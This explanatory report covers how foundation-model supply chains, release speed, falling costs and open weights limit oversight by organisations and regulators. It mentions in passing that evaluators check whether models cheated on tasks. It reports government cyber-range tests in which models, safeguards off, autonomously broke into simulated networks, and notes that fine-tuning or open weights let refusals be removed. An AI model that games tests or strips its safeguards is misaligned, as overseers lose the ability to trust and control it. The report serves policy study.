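# Why fast, widely accessible foundation models are hard for organisations and regulators to control

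## What foundation models are and who controls their use

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on very broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They chose "foundation" because such a model is incomplete on its own and serves as the common base for task-specific systems. European Union law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for roughly the same thing.

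The breadth of these models comes from how developers train them. An older, task-specific system learns one job from labelled examples. If it is trained on thousands of past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted", it can score new loans and nothing else. A foundation model learns by self-supervision, meaning that the data supply both the question and the answer. Software blanks out words in a passage, the model predicts them, and the software corrects it, over and over. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that to predict missing words well, the model has to form an internal representation of language, which it can then use for tasks nobody trained it to do. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early case, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights), compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor.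 It could take on a new task from a plain-language description, an ability its makers had neither trained for nor foreseen.

### Why one model ends up in so many products

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a study of what happens when many decision systems share components, points out that a developer recovers such costs only if the same model is used for many tasks. Adapting a finished model is much cheaper. A firm can write instructions for it or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Wang and colleagues note that the firm doesn't need to know how the developer built the original, and that the developer may not know the fine-tuning is happening.

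The upstream developer, which trains the model and first releases it, is unlikely to have the staff or specialist knowledge to turn it into a tool for hospital wards, law firms and tax offices. Downstream developers do that work by fine-tuning the model or otherwise modifying it. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, describe them as ranging from individuals to large corporations, spread across the world and probably still growing in number.

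Nobody has a full count of the products. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces relationships between organisations, starting from 36 model providers. The researchers ran Google searches for deals and partnerships month by month from November 2022, then used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. The resulting map links about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 when names that appeared only once or twice are excluded. The researchers checked 50 of the relationships by hand and found that 45 were correct in every detail and one had a wrong label. They could not access the sources for the other four. The totals include investors, chip makers and regulators, so they are not a count of products, and they miss private deals and most news that is not in English. Single chains in the data are easier to interpret. For example, ByteDance,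 the owner of TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft's Azure cloud, which places a third company between the model's developer and its user.

This sharing carries a risk that Bommasani and colleagues called homogenization. When most products in a field depend on a handful of models, an improvement or a flaw in one model can reach every product built on it.

### One patient letter, from developer to patient

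Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London has a tool that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell patients and their family doctors what happened in hospital. The hospital trust has used it since August 2025, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). The tool takes diagnoses, test results and other details from the medical record and writes a first draft, which a clinician edits and signs off. Jonathan Orritt, who helps run AI delivery at NHS England, said that Claude and ChatGPT write the drafts, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026).

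Anthropic and OpenAI, which make those models, therefore come first in the chain. They decide what the models learn, which requests the models should refuse and when a new version replaces an old one. They know a good deal from their own testing about where the models fail, but they cannot see how the models are used on the ward.

The next party is the cloud host, a company that runs models on its servers and rents out access. A tool at Stanford Medicine (2025) that helps doctors explain test results to patients follows the usual arrangement. It uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet through Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business. The arrangement for the London tool is less clear. The minutes of NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), a panel of medical, patient and data-protection bodies, record that all processing takes place in a secure environment in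 the UK and that the models retain no patient information. They do not specify whose servers run the models or what their operator can log.

The next link in the chain is usually a software firm. In London, NHS England and the American data company Palantir share this role. NHS England is the tool's official manufacturer, and Palantir supplies the platform it runs on. At this stage someone picks the model, decides which parts of the record go into it and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user's text. Organisations elsewhere in the chain can't see much of this. According to *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in system prompts, each organisation can add its own instructions but sees only the ones it wrote.

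The trust decides whether to use the tool, and its clinicians make the final decision on each letter. Clinicians write some parts themselves, including the account of any change in medication, and staff audit letters after discharge. But neither the trust nor its staff can look inside the model. If a doctor wants to know why a draft left out a diagnosis, the trust depends on whatever explanation is passed down the supply chain. In a case study, *AI Supply Chains* (2025) shows how explanations go wrong when a downstream developer has to base them on other companies' explanations.

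The patient, at the end of the chain, sees the letter. A patient who looks further can find NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Discharge Summary (AI Assisted DSUM) FDP product privacy notice*, last updated in August 2024. It explains that AI helps to draft the letter and lists the patient's rights to see and correct the data and object to its use. The NHS's national opt-out from data sharing does not apply, because the trust uses the data for the patient's own care. The notice names Palantir but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

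If the drafts began to leave out allergies, a clinician could correct a single letter, the trust could pause the tool, and NHS England could reword the instructions or switch to another model. Only Anthropic or OpenAI could change the model itself, and they might be the last to learn of the problem.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulation assumes the party it holds responsible both knows the risks and can control them. In an AI supply chain, knowledge of the risks often isn't passed along, because companies keep it confidential, don't realise they have created a risk, or can't see the risk until their components are combined with other companies'. The paper concludes that no single party understands or controls the whole chain. This is a legal argument rather than an empirical finding, but the London case fits it. In April 2026 the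 NHS panel was still asking for a diagram of how patient data pass through the tool and its language models. According to the panel's minutes, a data-protection assessment could not be finalised until the product reached "pilot stage", although Digital Health News reported that the trust had started using it eight months earlier. "Pilot" may have a narrower official meaning, but an outsider would still have had trouble establishing whether the tool was in service.

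### Four kinds of access

How much control an upstream developer keeps over a model depends on how it releases it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a seven-step scale, from models that outsiders cannot access to models released with all their code and data. Four kinds of access cover most cases.

A person using a finished app, such as a chatbot or the image generator Midjourney, can do only what the app allows. An application programming interface (API) lets another company send requests to the model from its own software and use the answers in its product. With hosted fine-tuning, the customer also retrains the model on its own data, but the model stays on the provider's servers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats this as joint production, in which the provider contributes the model and computing power and the customer contributes data and expertise.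 When a model's weights (its trained parameters) are downloadable, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, the customer can copy them and run the model on its own or rented machines.

| Kind of access | Monitoring by the developer | Filtering | Suspension | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished app | Can log every exchange | Can screen every request and answer | Can close a user's account | Can replace or withdraw the model for everybody |
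| API | Can log requests, but may not know who is behind them or why | Can screen requests and answers; the customer can add filters | Can cut off the customer, and with it the customer's product | Can withdraw the model, though products built on it may break |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Can also inspect the customer's training data | Can screen training data too, but fine-tuning may weaken the model's refusals | Can cut off the customer | Can delete the modified version |
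| Downloadable weights | None over copies that others run | Only refusals trained into the model, which others can remove | None beyond the terms of a licence | None; websites can only take down the files they host |

Apps, APIs and hosted fine-tuning all keep the model on machines run by the developer or its cloud partner, which gives the developer control over its use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that the operator of an API can limit how many requests a customer sends, check who its users are and block them at any time. It adds that fine-tuning can override a hosted model's safeguards even when the customer means no harm, and that supervision gets more expensive as the number of users grows. Where a cloud company resells the model, some of these controls may pass to that company, under contracts that outsiders seldom see.

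A developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit it, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model after release, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026). If somebody downloads the model's weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy. *MAIAM* argues for barring public downloads of the most capable models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which makes no case for or against open release, agrees that nobody can recall downloaded copies. Developers can set conditions for downloading a model, but on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, they often require no more than a username and an email address, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

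However, whoever runs a copy of the model takes over most of the controls the developer gives up. A hospital with an open-weight model on its own servers could log every request, apply its own filters and keep one version for as long as it liked. A hospital that rents a model through an API has no assurance of keeping the same version, since Solaiman and colleagues warn that the model can change without notice. The shift looks worse for regulators, who used to deal with a few large companies and now have to find everyone who holds a copy.

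### What control means and why it tends to come late

Controlling the use of foundation models means being able to know which models are in use and for what, decide whether a given use may go ahead, and correct or stop it when something goes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines control more narrowly, as the ability to influence a system's behaviour, which includes halting it. That definition is too narrow for organisations and regulators, because they cannot halt a use they have not noticed. In practice, a party can have some of these abilities without the others. The London trust can approve its tool and switch it off, but most of what it knows about the models is second-hand. A developer that has published its weights may learn of a harmful use from a newspaper and be unable to stop it.

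Regulators need all three abilities across thousands of organisations, and they usually have to get them through legislation. In 2011 the legal scholar Gary Marchant described the difficulty with this as the pacing problem, in which technology changes, wave after wave, faster than the law and institutions that govern it. Tekla Emborg, in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), found a clear example in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, dealt with systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT came out while the legislators were still negotiating. Emborg adds that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half years and ChatGPT two months. Three consumer products are weak evidence for the claim, which Emborg shares with Marchant, that the pace of change is exponential,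 but the pacing problem only requires that the law change more slowly than the technology.

Faster legislation would not help much if legislators did not know what to write. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but know too little about its effects to decide what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act before they have enough evidence may write useless rules, and governments that wait may let serious harm happen. Collingridge's dilemma is harsher because waiting also reduces governments' power to act.

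Foundation models fit the first half of the dilemma well, since even GPT-3's developers did not foresee what it could do. The second half fits less well, because a single model need not become entrenched. Its developer can withdraw a hosted model at any time. Reliance on the supplier lasts longer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) explains that software written around one model's quirks can be costly to move to another. People also get used to working with a tool. The team at Chelsea and Westminster told the NHS England panel that its tool reduces the time needed by 30 to 40 per cent, and doctors would have to find that time again if the tool were switched off. Collingridge also expected a technology to become entrenched years after it was introduced, which would leave time to learn about its effects. But a software firm can put a new model into a product that people already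 rely on as soon as the API offers it, before anyone outside the developer has had much chance to study it.

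## How model releases outpace rules and reviews

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted it as the company's fourth model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). That is an average of about 16 days between releases.

Other developers took longer, but still only weeks. In February 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, added OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to its running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, or about one new model every eight weeks.

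Companies sell large and small models side by side, so a new release doesn't always replace an old one, and even specialists struggle to check them all. METR puts each model through about 1,000 test runs. In theory these take a day, but the software often breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. METR's list of results, whose latest logged update was in May 2026, has no figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

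### How quickly models take on longer tasks

METR rates a model by its time horizon, the length of task at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long they take. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

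According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4, from 2023, had a time horizon of under four minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of about five hours and 20 minutes. The time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days among models released since 2023.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version with much longer tasks, which METR published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

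Even people who follow these figures closely have guessed too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40. By March, Cotra thought this forecast much too cautious, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of around 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but the 40 hours at the top of Cotra's original range is already a full working week.

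The rate of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January version and used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent however the analysis treated the human timings, but that a systematic error in those timings could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculates that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

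These findings all concern tasks with clear instructions and results that software can check. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for its researchers, the researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Office work is also messier than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A tenfold rise in the time horizon therefore doesn't mean that a company can hand over tasks ten times as long.

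### The British cyber tests

Models have improved very quickly at breaking into computer networks, a task with a checkable result. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests this ability by having models attack simulated networks called cyber ranges.

One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. The attacker has to explore the network, steal login details, move from machine to machine and finally take data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in nine stages. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

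In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the institute's ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models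 in UK cyber evaluation*, so the capability was not limited to one company's models.

The institute spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended defensive practices, and its designers left no deliberate way in. The results, published on 1 December, were lopsided:

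| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, who heads the institute, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

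The test conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, and it warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company might well notice 15 hours of probing. The comparison between models is harder to dismiss, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range.

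The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, but did not publish the government's findings until about two weeks after OpenAI had put the model on sale. OpenAI had announced in August that it could not rule out its "Critical" cyber rating for the forthcoming model, and it gave Astra that rating at launch. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

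### The AI Act's timetable

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators were still arguing over the most capable of these models in the last weeks of 2023, and Verfassungsblog describes industry lobbying to keep them out of the Act. The table shows the number of months since the proposal.

| Date | Step | Months |
|---|---|---|
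| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that covers general-purpose models | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | The first eight bans apply, including one on social scoring | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
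| December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications | 79 |
| August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts | 87 |

The last two dates are new. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, delayed the high-risk rules due in August 2026 by 16 months and those due in August 2027 by 12 months (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

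For high-risk uses, the 79 months consist of 39 to write and pass the law, a planned 24 for companies and authorities to prepare, and 16 that lawmakers added in 2026. Slow procedure accounts for much of the first period, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments, which meet in the Council, have to agree on the same text. Procedure doesn't explain the last 16 months, because EU lawmakers can evidently move fast on a narrow text that most of them support. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the Council adopted it about seven months later, on 29 June 2026. The same package added a ninth ban, on apps that make fake nude images of real people, which takes effect in December 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

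The practical reason for the postponement was a shortage of technical standards. The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms. A system must be suitably accurate, for instance, but the law does not specify how to measure accuracy in a tool that ranks job applicants. European standards bodies are supposed to turn these requirements into tests and procedures, and a company that follows the resulting standards is presumed to comply. The Commission asked for the standards in 2023, but they were not ready for August 2026. It originally proposed starting the high-risk rules once the standards were available, by December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council dropped the link to the standards and made those dates fixed. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and said in *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2026) that the postponement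 was meant to prevent legal uncertainty.

The postponement was still a political choice. Companies are allowed to show compliance without official standards, so lawmakers could have kept the old date and accepted a confused and expensive first year. But they were under pressure to cut burdens on business and make Europe more competitive. Raposo, who thinks the high-risk rules demand too much, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". The new dates both allowed more time for standards and responded to the political pressure, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the delay, though faster lawmaking would not have solved either problem.

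### How many releases overtake a review

If a review takes *L* days and a developer releases a new model every *r* days, then on average *L/r* new models come out before the review ends. The table gives *L/r* for Google's pace in autumn 2026 (*r* = 16) and OpenAI's pace over most of the year (*r* = 56).

| Process | L in days | At Google's pace | At OpenAI's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30-day review | 30 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
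| A six-month procurement | 182 | 11 | 3 |
| The delay to the rules for high-risk uses | 487 | 30 | 9 |
| The AI Act, from proposal to enforcement | 1,929 | 121 | 34 |

The bottom row is hypothetical, since developers released far fewer models in 2021. It applies to a law that is proposed now and takes as long as the AI Act did. Google's release pace may also prove temporary.

A 30-day review, the length of the US government's check before release, is close to the longest that can work. If the review starts on the day a model comes out and the next model follows 56 days later, the reviewers finish with 26 days to spare. If models come out every 16 days, the next one arrives about halfway through the review, and another arrives two days after it ends.

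If an authority has to review every model, L/r (the review time divided by the time between releases) is also the number of reviews in progress at once. At Google's autumn pace, an authority with one team and a 30-day review would receive about 23 models a year from Google alone and finish 12. With a second team, it could roughly keep up. But extra staff would not help a buyer whose six-month procurement ends with a decision about an old model.

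Buyers usually compare several suppliers. If three suppliers each released models as often as OpenAI, about ten new models would come out between a hospital opening its procurement and signing the contract. Over the same period, the time horizon of the best models would roughly triple if it kept doubling every 3.6 months. The hospital could still buy the model it tested, provided the supplier kept it available, but its list of options would be half a year old.

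The formula works less well for laws. A rule about sorting job applications applies to whichever model does the sorting, so most releases don't affect it. A new type of product, the general-purpose chatbot, did disrupt the Commission's 2021 draft, but that happened only once in the 39 months before the Act came into force. For a law, the relevant *r* is the time between changes that don't fit its categories, which can't be worked out from a list of releases.

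### Objections to the pacing claim

Many laws that don't mention AI still apply to it. Fraud and breaking into a network are illegal whichever model is used. Data-protection law covers the patient records in the London hospital's discharge tool, and will still cover them after the next model update. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says existing legislation gives some protection but not enough, because it is often impossible to find out why a system reached a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to prove. The Omnibus gives the critics some support, since the Commission can now limit the AI Act's application where the rules for products such as medical devices and toys already contain similar requirements for AI, and machinery no longer falls directly under the Act.

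The law still applies to fast-moving AI, for example through a general duty of care. That duty is less useful to people who have to prevent harm, because they need to know what the current model can do and can't learn that from a general duty.

Critics also argue that waiting produces better rules. The Commission would have written a different draft in 2023 than it did in 2021, and a rule about attacks on well-defended networks would have rested on guesswork in April 2026 but not in December. However, the institute got its evidence by spending five months on a test, not simply by waiting. Waiting can even delay evidence, because nobody can find out how well the high-risk rules work until companies have to follow them.

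Emborg argues for faster rule-making in a Verfassungsblog article, but accepts that giving the Commission wider powers to change the rules could weaken democratic control. Parliament and the Council can, however, object to such changes or take the powers back. Emborg is less worried that frequent changes would leave companies unsure of the law, because Europe is investing heavily in AI anyway. This view looks too relaxed now that Parliament has postponed the Act's main obligations to avoid legal uncertainty.

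The strongest objection to L/r itself is that a new version need not bring a new risk. In June 2026, Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with Claude Mythos 5, which improved only modestly on cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A better benchmark score may also change little in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

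If only a share *p* of new versions alters the risk that a review was meant to assess, the number of such versions released during the review is p × L/r. With *p* at one in five, a six-month procurement at OpenAI's pace would meet 0.65 of them instead of three. That is far more manageable, but *p* varies by use, and a reviewer can't tell from a release's name whether it alters the risk. Mythos 5 sounded like a major step but brought a modest gain in hacking ability. By testing both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the institute found that success on Zero Energy went from no runs with the first to every completed run with the second.

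## How low prices and open weights spread capable models

In April 2026, only Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated company network. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed it in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the institute and its US counterpart, found that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, still well behind the best American models, which averaged 28.5. But Moonshot published K3's weights before the end of the month, so anyone with enough computing power could then use an ability that one company had controlled in April.

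Capabilities spread because researchers find better training methods, chips get cheaper, developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, and some developers publish their models' weights. Better methods and cheaper chips take years to bring a leading model's capabilities within a small budget, while training on a stronger model's answers or publishing weights does so in months.

### The falling cost of training

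*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats training as two conversions, from money to computing operations and from operations to performance, such as accuracy on a test. In symbols, *p = f_a(f_h(i))*, where *i* is the money a developer spends, *f_h* gives the number of operations it buys and *f_a* gives the performance *p* that those operations produce. Chip makers improve *f_h* and researchers improve *f_a*, so the same performance costs less every year.

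Between 2006 and 2021, the computation a dollar bought from AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed to train an image classifier to a given accuracy halved every nine months as algorithms improved. Together, these trends cut the cost of training by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Actual costs fell at a similar rate. Training a classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a factor of 3.8 a year. The evidence for language models is thinner. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a factor of 3.2 a year.

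Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the richest developer, gets more performance for the same money. Suppose that models can write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) once they pass a certain level. The largest developer reaches that level first. As training gets cheaper, a mid-sized company reaches it too, and eventually an individual does, but by then the largest developer has a more capable model. Cheaper training therefore spreads each capability without closing the gap, unless the task has a ceiling. Programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost no room to improve.

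If a model costs *C* to train today and the cost falls by a factor *g* each year, it will cost *C/g^t* after *t* years. A developer with a budget of *B* can therefore match it after *t* = ln(*C/B*) / ln(*g*) years. The table assumes *C* is $300 million, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

| Budget | Wait if *g* = 2 | Wait if *g* = 3.2 | Wait if *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
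| $10 million | 4.9 years | 2.9 years | 1.5 years |
| $1 million | 8.2 years | 4.9 years | 2.5 years |
| $100,000 | 11.6 years | 6.9 years | 3.5 years |

If the cost of training a model of given capability falls 3.2-fold a year, the rate for GPT-3, a start-up with $10 million will be able to afford to train a model as good as today's best in about three years, and a university group with $1 million in about five. The wait will grow if large developers keep raising their training budgets, which Pilz and colleagues report were doubling every two years. At that pace, small developers would take about three and a half months longer to match each year's best model than to match the previous year's.

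These values of *g* come from measurements that stop in 2022, and leading developers have since become more secretive about their methods, so outsiders may not benefit from every improvement. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact value. Even if costs fell tenfold a year, the university group would still wait two and a half years.

Most people never train a model, so they care more about the price of using one, which can fall much faster than the cost of training. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 at a thirtieth of the cost. One launch isn't enough to calculate an annual rate, but Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

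The discount is smaller at the top of the market. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index and cost 60 per cent as much. The larger savings come from using a weaker model where it is good enough. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, put these savings at up to 50 times for routine work. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has an interest in these figures, but customers are behaving as if the savings were real.

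### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation makes it even cheaper to catch up with a stronger model. A developer sends that model many questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer avoids repeating much of the research that made the answers good. Distillation requires only an ordinary API account, not access to the stronger model's weights, so it is hard to tell apart from heavy use by a customer.

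The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly by distilling the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. A November 2026 report by two US congressional committee chairs cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from, to collect answers from American models. None of this establishes how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from distillation and how much from their developers' own work.

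Distillation may also copy a model's skills unevenly, which The Decoder suggests is one reason K3 did well on general tests and poorly on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of hacking to learn from. If that is right, a closed model's safeguards also slow the spread of its most dangerous skills to rivals. But they cannot have slowed it for long, since Moonshot's next model was far better at hacking three months later.

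### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index to when the open-weight model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at that date |
|---|---|---|
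| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was still Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

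Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average for 2026 at four months on its index of general ability, compared with about three in an estimate from October 2025. Mozilla fitted a trend to METR's time horizons and got 4.4 months, which means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open one can. For hacking, Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, in an analysis covered by Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

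The measured lag of open models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to how models perform on new tasks.

It is harder to establish whether the gap is closing. The same analysis finds it at its smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, finds it at its widest, nearly ten months, just one month earlier, with DeepSeek V3. It then shows the gap shrinking to 2 to 3.5 months by mid-2026. A single release can evidently move these estimates by half a year, so none of them supports a confident forecast. They all put the lag at under a year, though,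 which is less time than even a $10 million developer would have to wait according to the table of training costs. Governments and companies that want to use the lag to prepare therefore have months to do so.

### Why a developer cannot take a release back

A developer cannot monitor downloaded copies of a model because the weights are only a file of numbers (2.8 trillion of them for Kimi K3), and loading or running the file does not require contacting the developer. If the developer built a reporting function into the accompanying software, a user could run the weights with other software.

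To recall the model, the developer would have to get every holder to delete every copy, including copies it doesn't know about. It also can't repair a model that others hold. It can publish a corrected version, but each holder decides whether to install it, and anyone who values the old version for its faults will keep it. Pilz and colleagues call the spread of published weights irreversible for this reason. A licence doesn't change that. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes K3's terms as restrictive, but they give Moonshot grounds to sue only users it can identify, and people planning a break-in hide their identities.

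The tests of K3 show how little time there is to act on a bad result. Moonshot opened the model to users through its own service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes published their assessment, which found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits or attacking networks. A company that offers a model only through its own service could have added a new filter at any later date. Moonshot had four days to respond before its deadline for releasing the weights, which it published as planned.

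The best open-weight models are so large that some control over their use remains possible. Even with each weight stored in half a byte, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a laptop can hold in memory. Most people who want to use it have to rent it from a hosting company, which can log requests and close accounts much as a developer can. This control is weaker than a developer's because a customer whose account is closed can look for another host, and a well-funded attacker can run the model without one. It also weakens over time as smaller models that run on cheaper hardware catch up in capability.

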